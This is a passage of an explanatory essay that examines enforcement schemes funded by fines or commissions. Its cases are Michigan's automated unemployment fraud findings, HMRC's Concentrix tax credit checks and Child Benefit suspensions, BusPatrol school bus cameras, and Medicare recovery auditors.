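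By then legislators had found uses for the money. From October 2015 they let it pay for job training, and in some later budgets it replaced general tax revenue. In December 2016, the same week the 93% figure came out, they voted to take $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. Governor Rick Snyder signed that bill on 9 January 2017, according to the Detroit Free Press' *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* (2017). That day he also signed a bill barring the agency from finding fraud without human verification. David Blanchard, a lawyer for some of the accused, told the Guardian that the state was "balancing the books on the backs of Michigan's poorest and jobless".

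### Warnings, refunds and lawsuits

Two University of Michigan professors wrote to the Labor Department in late May 2015 about the surge in fraud cases. Their letter led to federal and state reviews, according to Bridge Michigan's *Reformer hired to fix Michigan's unemployment system quits as problems mount* (2020).

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his superiors ignored him, according to a second opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021). In August 2015 the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched off the automatic findings after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. In September a Labor Department official warned her that an automated system is not allowed to decide that someone has committed fraud. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. In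 November the department formally found a violation.

The agency was much slower to revisit cases it had already decided. A spokesman blamed employers for supplying inaccurate information and said "there's nothing wrong with the system", according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*. In the spring of 2016, the governor's office argued that state law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old. The Labor Department disagreed, according to Michigan Public (2016). By December the agency had repaid $5.4 million to 2,571 people.

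In February 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit, agreeing to keep the practices it had adopted since 2015. These included mailing fraud findings as well as emailing them, and not collecting while an appeal was pending, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). That July, the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. In August the agency announced the final review figures and the $20.8 million in refunds. The total was small relative to the 44,000 reversals because the agency had often collected nothing, and only 13% of the reversals announced in May involved a refund.

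The state's revised penalty law reduced the usual penalty for false statements for findings made from July 2018. The penalty had been as much as four times the overpayment, and it became equal to the overpayment, or one and a half times the overpayment for repeat offences. The law also required an employee to examine the facts independently before finding fraud.

The lawsuits over damages took longer. Grant Bauserman had protested on time against a bill for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. Three months later it decided that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people in his position could sue the state for damages under its constitution. The court treated the existing appeals process as an inadequate remedy for what the plaintiffs alleged.

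In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court held that two officials, Moffet-Massey and Geskey, were immune from the claims brought by Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs. The state had sent the remaining plaintiffs notices, they could have appealed before it took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate. Claims against two of the contractors were still pending.

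### Whether the money caused the errors

The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, argued in 2017 that spending the account on training created "a perverse incentive to collect as much in penalties as possible". In *The Midas Touch*, Gipson Rankin calls the case an example of "stategraft", a term for officials unlawfully taking people's property in ways that raise money for the state. The term can apply whether or not anyone designed the system to raise money.

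The best evidence of a push for more findings is the advice of a consultant, CSG Government Solutions. It urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh. It also suggested removing some of the questionnaire answers that cleared the claimant. But CSG wanted the questionnaire to make plain that it concerned fraud, and it wanted an examiner to review each decision the system recommended. The agency left the clearer wording out of its new questionnaire and dropped the warning that not replying would count against the claimant.

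An agency that profited from fraud findings might well choose this way, but so might one that wanted to save the wages of an examiner for every case. At about the time it introduced MiDAS, the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud, Undark reports. Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* links the system to Snyder's wish to run government like a business. The federal court's accounts of how officials built and ran MiDAS describe advice to find more fraud, but no instruction to bring in more penalties.

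The spending figures also count against a revenue motive. In each of the first two years of MiDAS, the state spent about $1.1 million from the account, barely more than the 1989 law set aside for fraud control. In 2016–17 legislators authorised $22.7 million for the agency's administration, but it used only $1.2 million because federal money covered most of its needs. It's hard to see why an agency would design a system to produce false fraud findings to fill an account it barely used. Legislators were keener to spend the money, but the law that opened the account to job training took effect two months after the automatic findings stopped. A desire for cheap enforcement, together with badly written rules, is enough to explain the design.

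Money may have played a larger part in the delay. By 2016 training programmes were drawing on the account, and every refund would shrink it. Without outside pressure, a finding that nobody appealed was almost certain to stand, and the agency's main financial risk was having to return what it had taken. But officials facing lawsuits had other reasons to deny that anything was wrong, and the review went ahead while legislators were spending the balance. The timing does not show which explanation is right.

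The agency's later conduct is hard to explain if it simply wanted to collect more penalties. A state audit of its handling of fraud during the pandemic, covered by WKAR in December 2023, found that it had set penalties too low about half the time and may have failed to charge another $840 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*. In 96.7% of the cases the auditors sampled, investigators had not tried to recover the money. The auditors traced the problem to faulty programming in MiDAS, which the agency was still using. Penalty income arguably mattered more to the agency by then. Gielczyk had expected it to rely more on the account as federal funding shrank, and a 2022 state budget law gave it $8.9 million from that account.

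However, the agency could still have been eager for penalties in 2014 even though it neglected them in 2021, because the pandemic was an unusual time. By then the agency had been through a scandal over false accusations, and it was handling nearly 6 million claims. Lawmakers from both parties had pressed it to get money out quickly, as it pointed out in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023). Some of the fraud also involved impostors, who are hard to identify, let alone bill.

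Even so, the same software charged people far too much in one period and too little in the other, which suggests that the agency more likely failed to check the software's work than tuned it for profit. Leadership turnover can't have helped. The director, Julia Dale, wrote in 2023 that the agency had gone through 11 directors in as many years. During the first period, the way the state handled penalties probably made neglect easier. A wrongful finding cost the agency almost nothing and sometimes brought in money, so the agency had no financial reason to look for mistakes.

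## Tax credit checks paid by results in Britain

From November 2014 to November 2016, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), paid Concentrix, an American-owned outsourcing firm, a percentage of the money saved when the firm stopped or cut a family's tax credits. This gave Concentrix a far more direct stake in finding errors than Michigan's officials had. Reviewers later overturned about 35,000 of the firm's decisions. In 2025 HMRC's own staff wrongly suspended thousands of families' Child Benefit, although nobody earned a commission.

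### Why HMRC hired a contractor

Tax credits topped up the incomes of about 4.4 million low-income families, at a cost of £28 billion in 2015–16. HMRC paid them based on an estimate of each family's circumstances and finalised the amount after the year ended, so mistakes were common. In 2010–11, overpayments from error and fraud were 8.1% of spending, or £2.3 billion. HMRC thought it needed more than 1,000 extra staff to cut the rate to 5.5%. Instead of hiring them, it looked for a company to do the work, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into HMRC's contract with Concentrix* (2017).

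HMRC ran a pilot in 2013 with another firm, Transactis, which investigated 16,569 cases for a fixed fee. Only 70% of its decisions were accurate, and a separate contractor answered 68% of the calls. HMRC concluded that a private firm could handle the volume. It chose payment by results for the full contract because this would shift the financial risk to the supplier. The pilot had not tested payment by results, and HMRC had previously used it only for collecting debts.

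The contract paid Concentrix 3.9% of savings, or 6.9% if savings passed certain thresholds. HMRC expected to save £1.03 billion and pay between £55 million and £75 million. It ended up paying £32.5 million and estimated savings of £193 million, after allowing for the cost of diverting its own staff to rescue the work.

HMRC blamed the shortfall on a late start and on Concentrix working through too few cases. Concentrix said there was less fraud and error to find. That explanation had some support, since the rate of fraud and error had fallen to 4.7% in 2013–14, before the contract began.

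### How silence became a paid result

HMRC first picked out claims with features that suggested a mistake, such as unusual childcare costs or an undeclared partner. Concentrix checked these against data from credit reference agencies and other companies. A joint bank account, for example, might suggest that a supposedly single parent had a partner. For the 2016 renewals, Concentrix narrowed about 1.6 million records to 324,000 people.

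The matches could be absurd. In the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), an MP described a Scottish woman whom Concentrix suspected of living with the shop chain RS McColl.

Concentrix wrote to each person asking for evidence within 30 days. During the annual renewals, the claimant had to prove that the claim was right. Yet the letter did not name the partner the claimant was suspected of living with, under a policy that Concentrix had taken over from HMRC. Claimants had to phone to find out the name.

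If no evidence arrived, Concentrix recorded this and HMRC's system stopped or reduced the award. HMRC counted as savings the past payments it could now recover and the future payments it would no longer make, and Concentrix earned commission on them. The claimant then had another 30 days to request a review, called a mandatory reconsideration. Concentrix lost the commission if the review overturned its decision. If the claimant did nothing, the decision stood and Concentrix kept the money, even though no one had shown that the partner existed.

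The original contract set a target average saving of £7,350 per undeclared partner case. A decision that saved this much earned Concentrix £287 at the 3.9% rate, and would have earned £809 at the 11% rate HMRC later agreed.

Besides taking back the commission on overturned decisions, HMRC could charge Concentrix £240 for each case it had to rework because the firm had ignored HMRC's guidance, but it never used this charge.

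HMRC checked a sample of decisions each month and paid commission only for the proportion that met its quality standard. But the check tested whether Concentrix had followed HMRC's procedures, which allowed it to stop payments to a claimant who had not replied. A decision could therefore pass and still be wrong about the claimant. Philip Cassidy, a senior vice president at Concentrix, told MPs that staff had told him they were uneasy about some decisions. He said that departing from the process could count against the firm under its contract.

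Concentrix itself caused some of the apparent failures to reply. Paul Eite, a single father of two, told the committee that he had posted his documents on the day the first letter came, in May 2016. When he rang four weeks later, Concentrix said it had a backlog and would contact him if there was a problem. In August it stopped his tax credits on the grounds that he had not replied, and he went seven weeks without them.

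### What the reversal figures measure

Over the life of the contract, Concentrix selected 948,000 cases for investigation. It found that 564,000 needed no change and handed 181,000 back to HMRC unfinished. HMRC's system ended another 94,000 awards because the claimants had missed the renewal deadline. Concentrix stopped or amended the remaining 108,000 or so, which the National Audit Office describes as around 12% of the cases investigated.

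By early December 2016, reviewers had dealt with 42,000 requests for reconsideration and found for the claimant in 35,000. The audit office calculated its headline reversal rate of 32% by dividing those 35,000 by all 108,000 decisions, including uncontested ones. Among contested decisions, the rate was about 85%.

Claimants requested reconsideration of about 20% of changed awards after the 2015 renewals (7,710 of 38,858) and 59% in 2016 (34,759 of 59,059). By 2016 they were sharing advice in Facebook groups, and MPs and journalists had taken up their cases, so the lower figure for 2015 may not mean that Concentrix made fewer mistakes that year.

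Until September 2016, Concentrix handled the reconsiderations itself. In July, the Social Security Advisory Committee, an official body, had warned that Concentrix staff had a financial reason not to overturn decisions. HMRC told MPs that 73% of reconsiderations had succeeded by the end of September. The overall rate rose to about 85% by December, so reviewers must have reversed an even larger share of the cases decided after HMRC took over. Concentrix may have been reluctant to reverse its own decisions, but the later cases also came from the worst months of the backlog, when a lot of evidence was unread.

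HMRC initially had no plan to re-examine uncontested decisions. It agreed to do so after pressure from the committee, according to Taxation's *HMRC agrees changes to checking process* (2017). Taxation's *HMRC goes extra mile* (2017) reports that reviewers were concerned enough about roughly 5,000 of 31,175 such decisions to contact the claimants.

One in six is far below the reversal rate for contested decisions, which suggests that people with good cases were more likely to object. But the file of someone who never replied may contain nothing that contradicts the original decision, so a review of the paperwork would miss many mistakes. The true share of wrongful decisions was probably above 32%, but nobody knows by how much.

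### A higher commission for a failing service

Between November 2014 and September 2015, Concentrix met 104 of its 242 monthly performance targets. In July 2015 it answered 4.8% of calls within five minutes, against a target of 90%. In September, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee raised concerns that the firm was threatening people and cutting off those who could not produce documents in time. In October, HMRC increased the firm's commission to 11%.

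Concentrix had asked for new terms because its income was lower than it had expected. In return, HMRC gained the power to deduct up to 10% of the commission for unanswered calls and unopened post. It eventually deducted £0.7 million, or 3% of the commission paid.

The record of 2016 doesn't fit very well with the idea that Concentrix cut off as many people as it could for the money. The firm planned to close as many as 30,000 cases a week that summer but averaged 6,200 between May and July. On 1 August it had 103,000 cases in which staff had not dealt with claimants' evidence within 30 days. Concentrix earned no commission on unfinished cases, so the backlog cost it money. It said it lost £20.5 million on the contract.

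The commission may still have contributed to the breakdown. When a contractor finds less error than it expected, its income falls, but it still has to pay people to read the post and answer the phones. Concentrix had planned for 189 call centre staff at the peak and never had more than 146.

In mid-August 2016, HMRC's system ended 45,508 awards in little more than a week because people had not renewed them, and a computer fault locked Concentrix out of claimants' files for 26 hours. The firm received 48,000 calls in one week and left 19,000 unanswered. Marie Crowley, a mother of two, went six weeks without payments and turned to food banks. She told MPs that Concentrix had suspected another adult of living in her house. The other adult was her daughter, who had just turned 18.

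HMRC stopped sending new cases on 7 September and announced six days later that it would not extend the contract. It moved an average of 670 staff onto the 181,000 unfinished cases and cleared them by early November.

In October, Cassidy assured MPs that Concentrix would earn nothing from decisions that reviewers overturned. But when HMRC and the firm agreed to end the contract in November, HMRC let it keep £6.9 million relating to such decisions, more than a fifth of everything it received. HMRC gave up recovering this money so that it could end the contract quickly and without litigation.

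MPs blamed both HMRC and Concentrix. According to Tax Adviser's *Tax credit compliance processes*, the Work and Pensions Committee condemned a "cut first, think later" attitude and found faults in both the checking process and how Concentrix ran it. Dunton (2017), in *HMRC 'woefully ill equipped' for Concentrix deal, MPs say*, reported that the Public Accounts Committee thought HMRC had lacked the commercial capacity to make payment by results work.

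Nick Lodge, an HMRC director general, had told the first committee that high reversal rates were not unusual in this kind of work, since some people send their evidence only after their payments stop. If so, HMRC could expect similar reversal rates without a contractor.

### The Child Benefit checks

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK to receive it. HMRC relied on parents to report that they had moved abroad, and some did not. In 2024 it began matching claims against Home Office travel records to find claimants who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The records consisted mainly of passenger details collected before travel, so they included people who had booked a flight but never boarded it.

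HMRC knew about this weakness. In its pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK, which removed 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC suspended payments in the other 3,656 cases while it made enquiries, and found that 61% of those claimants were ineligible.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what went wrong when HMRC expanded the checks in August 2025. The experienced staff were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary workers. It considered the payroll check too difficult for them and moved that check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Staff made this decision at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment.

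At the same workshop they agreed to send a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which was probably most of the claimants involved. The travel data also went back five years instead of one, so some parents came under suspicion for trips they had made before their child was born. HMRC noticed this only after the checks had started.

By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Irish Republic, crossing a land border where nobody recorded their return. HMRC's chief executive told MPs in a letter that 744 of 826 claimants in Northern Ireland had turned out to be eligible (Marks, 2026).

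By late July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of all the suspended claimants as eligible and about 9,300, or 39%, as ineligible. A National Audit Office press release gives a lower figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants, apparently because it leaves out the 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after a late payroll check.

HMRC's totals are only a rough guide to the number of mistakes. Once the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some of the 14,400 counted as eligible may have moved abroad. It also ended the payments of people who never replied, so some of the 9,300 counted as ineligible may have been eligible. The ineligible total rose from about 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February, as would be expected if HMRC was closing the cases of people who had not replied, although its figures do not count them separately.

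HMRC was also testing claims by whether claimants responded, without paying anyone for it. In an internal document, it defended suspending child benefit immediately partly as a way of "prompting customers to contact us", according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

HMRC realised in mid-October that it had a problem, as calls rose and MPs and journalists raised cases. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month. It had completed 76% of the enquiries into people it eventually found eligible by mid-November, and 93% by the end of December. When it restarted in March 2026, it opened only 50 new cases a week, began each with a payroll check and gave people at least a month to reply before it suspended anything.

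Officials earned no commission, but they did have to deliver savings. The government had paid for 180 new staff, expecting to save £355 million over five years, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. HMRC tracked the losses it prevented but had no direct targets for how claimants fared. Marks now expects smaller savings, and HMRC is considering searching a longer period of travel history to make up some of the difference, with safeguards against repeating the earlier mistakes.

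### What the two cases can show

| | Concentrix, 2014–2016 | Child Benefit, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Contractor on commission | HMRC staff |
| When payments stopped | After a request for evidence | At the start of the enquiry |
| Payments stopped or changed | 108,000 | 23,794 |
| Later restored or corrected | 35,000 (32%) | About 14,400 (61%) |

Mass error can clearly happen without payment by results. The staff who worked without a commission even had the higher reversal rate, but mainly because they stopped payments before asking any questions. If Concentrix had done the same, it would have wrongly suspended at least the 564,000 people whose awards needed no change, about three-quarters of the cases it completed. Any effect of the commission is more likely to show in how many people the checks reached, how long the problems lasted and how quickly anyone corrected them.

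Concentrix's checks reached far more people, but HMRC had ordered them on that scale, wanting up to 1.5 million extra investigations a year. Paying by results probably made an order that large easier to approve, because HMRC did not have to set aside the full cost in advance. A fixed budget would have forced it to decide how many checks were worth paying for.

The trouble also lasted longer under Concentrix. Its phone service collapsed during the 2015 renewals and again in 2016, whereas HMRC halted its own checks about two weeks after recognising the problem. A firm that earns money only from finding errors has little reason to suggest a pause. But HMRC could have insisted on one in 2015 and instead renegotiated the contract. HMRC might have been just as slow to drop a contractor on a fixed fee, since ending any large contract early can be costly.

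Once HMRC recognised a crisis, it moved at a similar speed with Concentrix and with Child Benefit. Its contract team stepped in at Concentrix on 15 August 2016, and about three weeks later HMRC sent its own staff to help and stopped passing on new cases. The Child Benefit changes took two to four weeks. The clearest difference is that a year passed between the first warnings about Concentrix and the crisis.

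Two cases cannot show how much of what happened that year was due to the commission. A private firm did the checks in one case and civil servants did them in the other, and they used different data to check different benefits under different rules. HMRC's managers in 2025 could also remember what had happened in 2016. Both cases are well known because they went badly, so they cannot be used to judge commission schemes that ran without trouble.

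The 2013 pilot comes closest to the missing third case, because Transactis was a private contractor paid a fixed fee. Transactis was 70% accurate, worse than Concentrix later, which probably averaged around 90%, judging by the commission HMRC withheld for poor quality. But the pilot lasted only a few months and covered simpler work. HMRC could have learned much more by giving similar cases to two teams, paying only one a commission, and back-checking both.

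## School bus cameras paid for by fines

A police officer has to approve every fine from a school bus camera in the United States. This is a stronger check than HMRC had on Concentrix, which could stop a family's tax credits without HMRC approving the decision first. BusPatrol, a Virginia company, runs cameras on about 35,000 buses in 24 states and often takes more than half of the fine money. Police reject many of its clips, but some forces reject far more than others. The company and its public partners collect fines only when drivers fail to stop for the bus.

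### How a passing car becomes a fine

When a school bus stops, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and drivers in both directions generally have to stop. BusPatrol installs cameras on the buses without an upfront charge. The cameras record cars that pass while the sign is out, AI software picks out possible violations, and BusPatrol sends those clips to the police. If an officer finds that the driver broke the law, the company mails the car's owner a fine, usually between $225 and $300.

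*School bus camera system creates thousands of citations* (2025) sets out the terms of the contract for Allentown, Pennsylvania, which LehighValleyNews.com spent months obtaining. Of each $300 fine, the state gets $25, the local police get $25, BusPatrol gets $150 (60% of the remainder), and the school district gets $100. From its share, the district also pays BusPatrol a technology fee of $85 per bus per month. For 138 buses, the fee is $11,730 a month, which takes 118 paid fines to cover. The district's early income also went towards repaying BusPatrol's investment. The district received nothing for four years, then about $26,000 between July and late October 2025.

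Fees can leave a local government with much less revenue than its contractual share. Rockland County, New York, gives BusPatrol 55% of the revenue, but Traster, in *Nearly 90 Percent Of Contested BusPatrol Tickets Were Dismissed in 2024*, calculates that the county kept only about 32% after fees. The county also had to pay the deputies who reviewed the clips and the lawyers who handled hearings. A Bloomberg Businessweek investigation of BusPatrol, carried by Type Investigations, gives the figures for Richmond, Virginia.

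| | Company's share on paper | Fees on top | What the public body kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allentown | 60%, after $50 in surcharges | $85 per bus per month | Nothing for four years |
| Rockland County | 55% | About $1 million in 2024 | 32% in 2024 |
| Richmond | 60% | $37,800 per month | 11% in 2021–2024 |
| Miami-Dade County, first contract | 70% | None | 30% |

BusPatrol says it has to recover the cost of equipment that taxpayers would otherwise buy. It also says the cameras sometimes cost more to run than the fines bring in, and that it covers the difference.

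### What a safer bus stop costs

In the Easton school district, near Allentown, four consecutive blocks of one road produced 69% of the citations. The road has several lanes and no physical barrier down the middle, so traffic on both sides has to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. Suppose Allentown had a bus stop on a road like this, and moving the stop or building a barrier cut paid fines across the city from 250 a month, close to the 2024–25 average, to 150.

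| Monthly income under Allentown's terms | 250 paid fines | 150 paid fines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BusPatrol, including its technology fee | $49,230 | $34,230 | −30% |
| School district, after the fee | $13,270 | $3,270 | −75% |
| Police | $6,250 | $3,750 | −40% |

Drivers would save $30,000 a month and children would be safer, but everyone who runs the programme would lose money. The district would lose the largest part of its income, because its fee stays the same however many drivers stop. Somebody would also have to pay for the barrier. Polinsky's private enforcers had a similar reason to avoid deterring too many offenders, but here the public body has that reason too.

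Montgomery County, Maryland, has issued more than 375,000 tickets and $92 million in fines. More than 11,500 of the tickets came from one stop, outside an apartment building on East-West Highway in Silver Spring. Maryland lets oncoming drivers continue if a physical median separates them from the bus. The road at this stop has painted turn lanes, which look somewhat like a median but don't count as one.

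In the 2025 fiscal year, 89% of the tickets at the county's ten most ticketed locations went to drivers coming the other way. Many may not have known the rule. In a federal survey, drivers asked about oncoming traffic on a road without a median gave the wrong answer about half the time. Montgomery's own school bus drivers received more than 300 citations for passing each other between 2015 and 2023.

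David Moon, a state legislator, wants the county to move the most ticketed stops and build more medians. The county says moving stops could put children at greater risk, and that it has found no safety concerns at most of these locations. It has repainted some crosswalks and repaired signals. But if the stops are safe, it's hard to see what thousands of fines a year achieve there. Fox 5 DC's *Montgomery County police issue 269 school bus citations* (2026) lists the three most ticketed locations of 2025–26. All three were already in the top ten in Montgomery County's *2023 MontCo School Bus Monitoring System Report*.

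Moon also proposed warnings for first-time offenders who pass a bus from the opposite direction on certain wide roads. BusPatrol's chief growth officer, Steve Randazzo, said this would put students at risk. He may believe that, but warnings also bring in no money. A law Moon wrote will require the county to move some of the stops with the most tickets, starting in 2029.

### Whether drivers pass fewer buses

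Critics of the Montgomery programme point out that the county issued 36 citations per active camera in 2020 and 34 in 2025. This comparison understates the fall, because the pandemic closed schools for part of the 2020 fiscal year and so lowered that year's figure. The rate was 68 in 2018, but the number of active cameras roughly tripled between 2018 and 2023, and the county may have put the first ones on its busiest routes. The rate was 37 in 2022 and 35 in 2023, so it had hardly moved for several years when total citations dropped by 19.1% in 2025–26.

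Results elsewhere are mixed. Bloomberg Businessweek obtained figures from 17 public agencies that work with BusPatrol. Citations per bus rose at seven agencies and fell at three. The other seven had no usable per-bus comparison, but total citations rose at three of them and fell at four.

Howard County, Maryland, is one of the better cases. BusPatrol's president told CBS News that violations there had halved since 2021 (*Fewer drivers are illegally passing school buses in Howard County, data shows*). Police counted nearly 8,300 citations in 2024–25, about 1,000 fewer than the year before. County records show a smaller fall of 12%, but over a shorter period, from 2022 to 2024. Westchester County, New York, reports that citations fell 23.8% in 2025–26, from 17,867 the year before.

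These declines suggest that a programme funded by fines can still change how people drive, but the cameras may be only part of the cause. Howard County also spent its share of the money on safety projects and driver education. In Suffolk County, New York, where citations fell by more than 35% in three years, a local law reserves 20% of the revenue for safety awareness. Citations can also fall because police become stricter about which clips they accept. In 6 of 15 communities with data, reviewers were rejecting a growing share of clips.

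BusPatrol often points out that about 90% of drivers who receive a ticket never get another. This is weak evidence that fines deter drivers, because if 10% of all drivers got a ticket at random each year, 90% of those ticketed this year would avoid one next year even if the fine had no effect on their driving.

It is even harder to measure whether the cameras prevent injuries, because such collisions are rare. Traster cites 61 deaths nationwide between 2000 and 2023 from drivers illegally passing stopped school buses. A Montgomery County audit in 2019 found no evidence that collisions had fallen. At least three drivers have hit children at the county's bus stops since 2017, compared with none in the five years before the cameras, but the numbers are too small to show that the programme made anything worse.

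Red-light cameras offer a better test because crashes at junctions are common. Houston voters ended the city's camera programme in a 2010 referendum. In *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks*, a 2020 paper, Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher used 12 years of police accident records to study the cameras' effects. They found that the cameras had changed the mix of accidents, but found no evidence that they had reduced total accidents or injuries. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a fine is less likely to hit a crossing car but more likely to be hit from behind.

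Stopping for a school bus can also risk a rear-end collision. Wayne Coats, the sheriff of Harnett County, North Carolina, recalled clips of drivers who would have faced that risk if they had stopped. His officers rejected those clips, and he said BusPatrol was unhappy about it.

### How many tickets are wrong

In Rockland County, local courts dismissed 115 of the 134 contested tickets they decided in 2024, or 86%. But BusPatrol issued 24,036 tickets that year, and another 1,727 drivers were still waiting for a hearing.

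As with Concentrix's decisions, the people who object are not a random sample. Drivers whose video shows they had no time to stop have more reason to spend a day in court over $250, although some innocent drivers pay because they can't miss work or don't know they can object. The 86% dismissal rate therefore probably overstates the error rate among all tickets, while the 115 dismissals, about 0.5% of tickets issued, almost certainly understate it. If courts dismissed the waiting cases at the same rate, the total would reach about 1,600, or 7% of all tickets, which still leaves out mistaken tickets that nobody contested.

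The county uses a different count. Rockland County Times' *Bus Safety Program Sees Violations Drop 30%+* (2025) reports that about 900 citations ended without a fine in 2024, including some that never reached a hearing, and about 100 in 2025. The fall could equally reflect greater accuracy or slower hearings, since a case cannot be dismissed before it is heard.

Courts also differ over what counts as a mistake. In the Allentown area, hearing officers cleared 35 of 165 drivers, or 21%. In Montgomery County in July 2025, reporters watched a judge hear dozens of cases and reduce or cancel the fine in every one. The judge found that the drivers could not have stopped in time, had misread the road or had endangered nobody. Some of them had technically broken the law, so their tickets were not strictly wrongful flags, even though the judge thought the full fine was unfair.

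BusPatrol's main answer to complaints about accuracy is that police decide which clips lead to tickets. Between September 2024 and October 2025, Allentown's officers approved 96% of the clips they reviewed. Officers in nearby Salisbury approved 42%, and those in Bethlehem, Wilson and Easton approved between 58% and 76%. At Salisbury's rate, Allentown would have issued about 3,800 tickets instead of 8,598.

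Allentown's police chief said that most violations were obvious and that officers spent one to two minutes on each. The city's streets may produce clearer cases, but a gap this wide suggests that the forces also use different thresholds. The $25 police receive per fine probably doesn't explain the gap, since it appears to be the same across Pennsylvania.

Human reviewers also missed errors in New York City, where cameras from the start-up Hayden AI detect cars blocking bus lanes. *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (Rose, 2025) describes about 800 tickets that the transit authority blamed on a programming error. Drivers received about 3,000 more during what should have been a 60-day warning period. City staff were supposed to check each video, but they let through hundreds of tickets for legally parked cars.

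One driver received about a dozen tickets and made little progress in court until a television station covered the story. The authority then voided the tickets and refunded payments. Hayden AI called the fault a configuration issue, which can happen under any form of pay. The cameras may still be worth having, since the authority says buses on the routes that use them run 5% faster and have 20% fewer collisions.

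### Miami-Dade's missing hearings

Miami-Dade County, Florida, tried to keep its reviewers' pay separate from the number of fines. Under an agreement attached to the county's *Resolution No. R-30-24* (Bonzon-Keenan, 2024), BusPatrol paid the police for the hours they spent reviewing clips, "whether approved or dismissed", so an officer's force earned nothing extra when the officer approved a doubtful clip.

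The programme began in May 2024 and had sent out 120,000 notices by 19 December. Deputies had rejected 27,440 clips by the following February, but they missed some basic errors. Florida lets drivers pass a bus on the far side of a raised median, and the Miami Herald's *‘Stealing from us’* found drivers who had been fined $225 for doing so. At least 19 people reported this mistake to the newspaper and its partner, The Tributary, in response to an appeal for stories, so the number is weak evidence of how common the mistake was. Hourly pay had removed the reward for approving bad clips, but it gave nobody a reason to check them more carefully.

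Drivers could request a hearing, but by January 2025 the courts had not scheduled any. Only five challenges had reached the court system. Nearly 1,000 more arrived two days after reporters asked the sheriff's office about the delay. The office blamed a filing portal, while the courts said the state had given them the work without funding extra judges or hearing officers. In the earlier formula, r, the chance of reversal, was close to zero.

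In April 2025 Sheriff Rosie Cordero-Stutz stopped reviewing clips, which shut the programme down. The Miami Herald's *‘Significant errors’* reports that many drivers had received traffic citations with the wrong number and the original $225 fine instead of $344. Drivers who paid $225 still owed $119 and could lose their licences. When drivers tried to appeal, court staff could not find their cases.

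A judge dismissed 5,400 contested violations that spring, but nobody told the drivers, according to an audit that the Miami Herald covered in *Audit* in February 2026. BusPatrol said it had not sent notices because public officials had not given it confirmed instructions. The auditors also found that the company issued citations after police had voided the charges, a finding BusPatrol disputed. In a covering memo in *Audit of the District’s School Bus Safety Program*, Goodman (2026) wrote that parts of the company's response "didn't align with the evidence".

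Poor coordination accounts for many of the errors, so greed does not explain all of this. More than 40,000 uncontested violations never became court citations, which put nearly $10 million of the school district's revenue at risk. BusPatrol also stood to lose its share, and said the delay had begun as leniency while drivers got used to the cameras. The Miami Herald's *Audit reveals weak vetting of Miami-Dade’s troubled school bus camera program* describes an earlier audit, which found that the district had no process for verifying the revenue BusPatrol reported. Even so, until the sheriff stepped in, the programme kept earning money while drivers waited for hearings.

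The cameras returned in May 2026 under an agreement that Miami-Dade County Public Schools and BusPatrol (2026) renewed for up to 10 years. Deputies now check each clip against a questionnaire, and state hearing officers handle disputes. Hits 97.3's *More Than 27,000 Miami-Dade Drivers Have Been Caught Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports more than 27,000 new citations in about four months. The pace was much slower than in 2024, although the summer holidays took up more of this period.

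The Miami Herald's *Miami-Dade Public Schools relaunching controversial bus camera program* reports that BusPatrol now receives $225 per bus per month and $65 from each $225 fine, compared with $157.50 per fine before. More of its income is now fixed, so it loses less when a driver stops for a bus. But if the district keeps the other $160, the district's income from each fine has more than doubled, from $67.50. With nearly 900 buses, the district owes BusPatrol about $200,000 a month and would need more than 1,200 paid fines a month to cover that.

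## Medicare auditors paid a share of what they recover

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, pays private firms a percentage of the money they recover from hospitals. Hospitals filed so many appeals against these auditors that the appeals system could not cope, whereas drivers in Miami-Dade struggled to get a hearing. Shi (2024) found in *Monitoring for Waste* that every dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29, with no detectable harm to patients. This is the strongest evidence that overseers paid a share of what they recover can do good, although the study measures the effect of more auditing and does not test other ways of paying for it.

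### How the audits work

Medicare traditionally gave its contractors a fixed annual budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program*, Congress required that the recovery auditors be funded only through contingency fees. After a pilot in six states from 2005 to 2008, the programme went national in 2009. Four firms each covered one region and kept 9% to 12.5% of what they reclaimed.

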